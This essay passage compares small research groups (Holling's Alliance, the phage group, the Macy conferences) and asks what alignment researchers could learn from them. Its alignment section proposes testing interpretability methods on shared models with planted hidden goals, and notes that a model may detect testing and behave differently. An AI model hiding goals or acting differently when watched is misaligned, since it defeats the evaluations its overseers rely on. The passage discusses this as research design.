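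The Alliance did much of its thinking in small retreats, often on islands. The sociologist John Parker observed the Alliance and similar groups. According to *Case Study and Methods*, a chapter of his book *Island Time* (2025), Holling had worked out his own theory of how groups interact and a set of social practices for making them creative in earlier collaborations. A member told Parker that they looked for people who were "good on islands", according to Parker's slides *New Trends in Scientific Integration* (2005). These people were experts, enjoyed hearing ideas unlike their own, and after a five-day workshop would be singing songs and writing limericks with everyone else. Others met the first two conditions but lacked what the member called "the people sense".

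Another member said that science is mostly skeptical, and rightly so, but that the Alliance cared more about having new ideas and testing them. People could suggest something crazy without anyone dismissing it. MIRI similarly advises a listener to hold back criticism until an idea has taken shape, but in the Alliance a whole group did this for days.

In their 2012 study of the Alliance, Parker and Edward Hackett attribute the group's creativity largely to emotion. They call the retreats "hot spots" and "hot moments", meaning remote places and short, intense periods of work. People who live and eat together for several days with few distractions come to trust each other, so they can propose half-formed ideas and are less likely to take criticism as an attack. The excitement of a retreat also keeps them working on an unpopular theory after they go home.

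Hackett and colleagues describe similar working groups at synthesis centers, which bring together about 5 to 15 people from different fields for a few days. The groups alternate between inventing ideas and criticizing them. According to Hackett and colleagues, the groups accomplish in days what takes other groups months or years. That is a strong claim to base on observation, because organizers may invite people who already have the data and part of the answer. The brainstorming experiments are another reason for caution, because people lost ideas while they waited to speak. But those students had only minutes together, while a retreat gives people time to think alone and return to an idea on a later day.

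Parker's slides also compare the Alliance with two large projects that combined ecology and social science, one in Baltimore and one in Phoenix.

| | Alliance | Baltimore | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per article | 12.3 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Average impact factor of its journals | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Articles with a social scientist as an author | 41% | 71% | 17% |

The Alliance's articles had about twice as many citations as Baltimore's and almost three times as many as Phoenix's, but the Alliance also published in journals whose papers people cite more. If citations rose in proportion to a journal's impact factor, moving Baltimore's articles to the Alliance's journals would raise their average from 6.2 to about 11, and moving Phoenix's would raise theirs to almost 9. The choice of journals could therefore account for most of the Alliance's lead over Baltimore and about half of its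 lead over Phoenix. But better ideas may have gotten the Alliance into those journals. Judging by the third row, having more social scientists on the papers probably didn't make the difference, though three organizations are too few to be sure.

### When a group of friends has to grow

The Alliance's closeness also caused problems. Parker and Hackett found that the same bonds that helped members be creative made outsiders more likely to be skeptical and their skepticism harder to handle. Someone who wasn't on the island sees a sweeping theory from a circle of enthusiastic friends. The group needed newcomers to spread its ideas and challenge them, and it brought in younger researchers through a network of young scholars. But Parker and Hackett warned that a larger and more diverse membership could weaken the emotional culture behind the group's early successes.

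A group of 12 has 66 pairs of people, and a few five-day retreats may be enough for each pair to have a real conversation. A group of 40 has 780 pairs. At that size, most members have to trust people they barely know, so they need rules, committees and some way to decide who speaks for the group.

Parker studied the Alliance for 15 years in all, and the later history he recounts in *Collapse* (Parker, 2025) supports the warning. The members tried to become a formal organization while keeping their customs and friendships. They split over what to do next and became worse at making decisions together. In the end they chose to dissolve the group and reorganize. Parker uses the Alliance's own terms to describe it as resilient but stuck in a state nobody wanted.

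By then, the leaders were asking Parker at crucial moments for advice based on his research, and his answers influenced their decisions. This involvement makes his account unusually well informed, but it also means the account can't be an independent test of his theory.

Ending the Alliance doesn't make it a failure, because it had become one of the main groups of theorists in sustainability science, and others can use its concepts without being members. A research group doesn't have to last as long as its results, and closing it at the right time frees its members to do other work.

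### What coherent groups have in common

In 1972 Mullins and Belver Griffith compared groups that had changed several sciences. They called these coherent groups, which Hackett and colleagues describe as small, emotional and in very close contact. Mullins and Griffith found that such groups had a recognized intellectual leader, an organizer (sometimes the same person), a geographical center and a fairly short period of intense activity. Members often saw themselves as rebels against the rest of their field, or as an elite within it.

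The phage group fits this pattern well. Delbrück led and organized it, and its members spent their summers at a common center, Cold Spring Harbor. Holling's Alliance also fits, if a series of islands counts as a center.

But the Macy conferences also come close to fitting. McCulloch chaired all ten and had strong views about the brain, Fremont-Smith organized them, they began in New York, and the series lasted less than eight years. It's fair to object that people who meet for two days once or twice a year aren't a coherent group, but that would mean daily contact matters more than the leader or the organizer, and the Alliance didn't have much daily contact either.

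The three groups differed more clearly in what their members could do between meetings. Phage researchers had seven viruses and a method to work with. Alliance members could use regional case studies and what the group called minimal models, which were mathematical models with as few parts as possible. Participants in the Macy conferences left with an exciting idea about feedback, and each had to find a use for it alone. Some did this brilliantly, but there was little reason for their results to build on one another.

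Parker (2025), in *Introduction*, instead objects that mapping who is connected to whom can't capture how a group comes up with a new idea. For example, Mullins's data can show that two people were in touch in 1946, but not whether one had just talked the other out of a mistake. Parker's method deals with this problem, but it took him 15 years to study one group closely.

### Viruses and alignment

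The phage group looks like an attractive model for alignment researchers because it began with two people, and its founders were new to the subject and had to decide what the problem was. But their experiments also produced results within a day or two, and few sciences have had feedback that fast. In the stopping model, faster feedback is worth more than a better rule for giving up.

Some alignment research now gives results this quickly. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, got a score about every half hour, and a group that wants to know whether a certain kind of training makes a model more sycophantic can find out within a week. But a group asking what it means for a system to have a goal has no such experiment to run, and doesn't yet know what it would measure. An alignment group that copies the phage group's meetings and summer course without having anything like its experiments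 may end up with something closer to the Macy conferences.

Such a group can still look for steps that people can check. Pitts ended one argument by finding an error in a calculation, and the Alliance relied on small mathematical models because nobody can repeat the history of a lake. One member admitted that some of the Alliance's hypotheses were totally untestable. To test a proposed definition of "goal", the group could list ten simple systems, such as a thermostat, a chess program and a falling rock, agree which of them have goals, and then apply the definition to each. This takes an afternoon and can show that the definition is wrong, though it can't prove that the definition is useful.

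Alignment researchers could copy an agreement on shared materials more easily than the speed of the experiments. Interpretability groups could agree to try every new method on the same few models, including some in which other researchers have planted a hidden goal. If one method found the goal and another didn't, both teams would know they had studied the same model.

This would be less useful than the original treaty for two reasons. A phage from 1944 is still a good guide to phages today, and much of what biologists learned from it also held for other living things, but companies replace their AI models within months, and a method that works on an old model may fail on its successor. The groups might do better to agree on a procedure for planting the goals and apply it to a new model each year. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a virus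 can't do.

Another danger is that planted goals might be unrepresentative of natural ones, just as Lwoff's work showed that T1 to T7 were unrepresentative of phages that lie dormant. Comparable research also tends to crowd out work that can't be compared yet, so at least a few people should keep working on models outside the agreement.

Alignment researchers may also have less time. It took about a decade to get from Luria and Delbrück's first meeting to regular annual conferences. Researchers who expect dangerous systems within a few years can't rely on a course that takes ten summers to produce 30 good colleagues. But they can borrow the practices that worked immediately, such as the treaty, which benefits two laboratories the first time they compare results.

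### The groups that nobody studied

All three groups became famous enough for someone to write their history. This makes it hard to learn from what they had in common, because forgotten groups may have had it too.

Suppose 100 small groups start work in unsettled fields and ten succeed. A historian studies only those ten and finds that nine held retreats. If 81 of the 90 failed groups also held retreats, the success rate was 10% both with and without them. If only 27 of the failed groups held retreats, the success rate was 25% with them and under 2% without. The historian would see the same evidence in both cases, and so couldn't tell whether retreats help a great deal or not at all.

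The same is true of a charismatic founder, a summer course or a sense of being rebels. Many rebellious groups with a gifted leader and a favorite meeting place must have failed, but few people write memoirs about them. The Macy conferences are useful partly because they come closest to such a failure. But they are a poor substitute for an ordinary one, because people remember them for their famous participants and for ideas that spread.

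This objection is weaker against practices with a clear mechanism. Two laboratories can check each other's results only if they study the same thing, so we can see why sharing viruses would help without knowing how many failed groups also did it. It is much less clear why limericks would matter, so the case for them depends almost entirely on counting how many successful and failed groups wrote them, which nobody has done.

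To judge how often small groups lead to new research, a historian would need a list of groups made before anyone knew how they would turn out. The Macy Foundation may have left one. It held other series of conferences in the same years as the cybernetics ones and in much the same format, on subjects such as blood clotting and aging. Comparing the series would show whether the format usually led to new research or whether cybernetics is just the one people remember. Alignment funders have similar lists in their grant records, which include groups that never published a retrospective.
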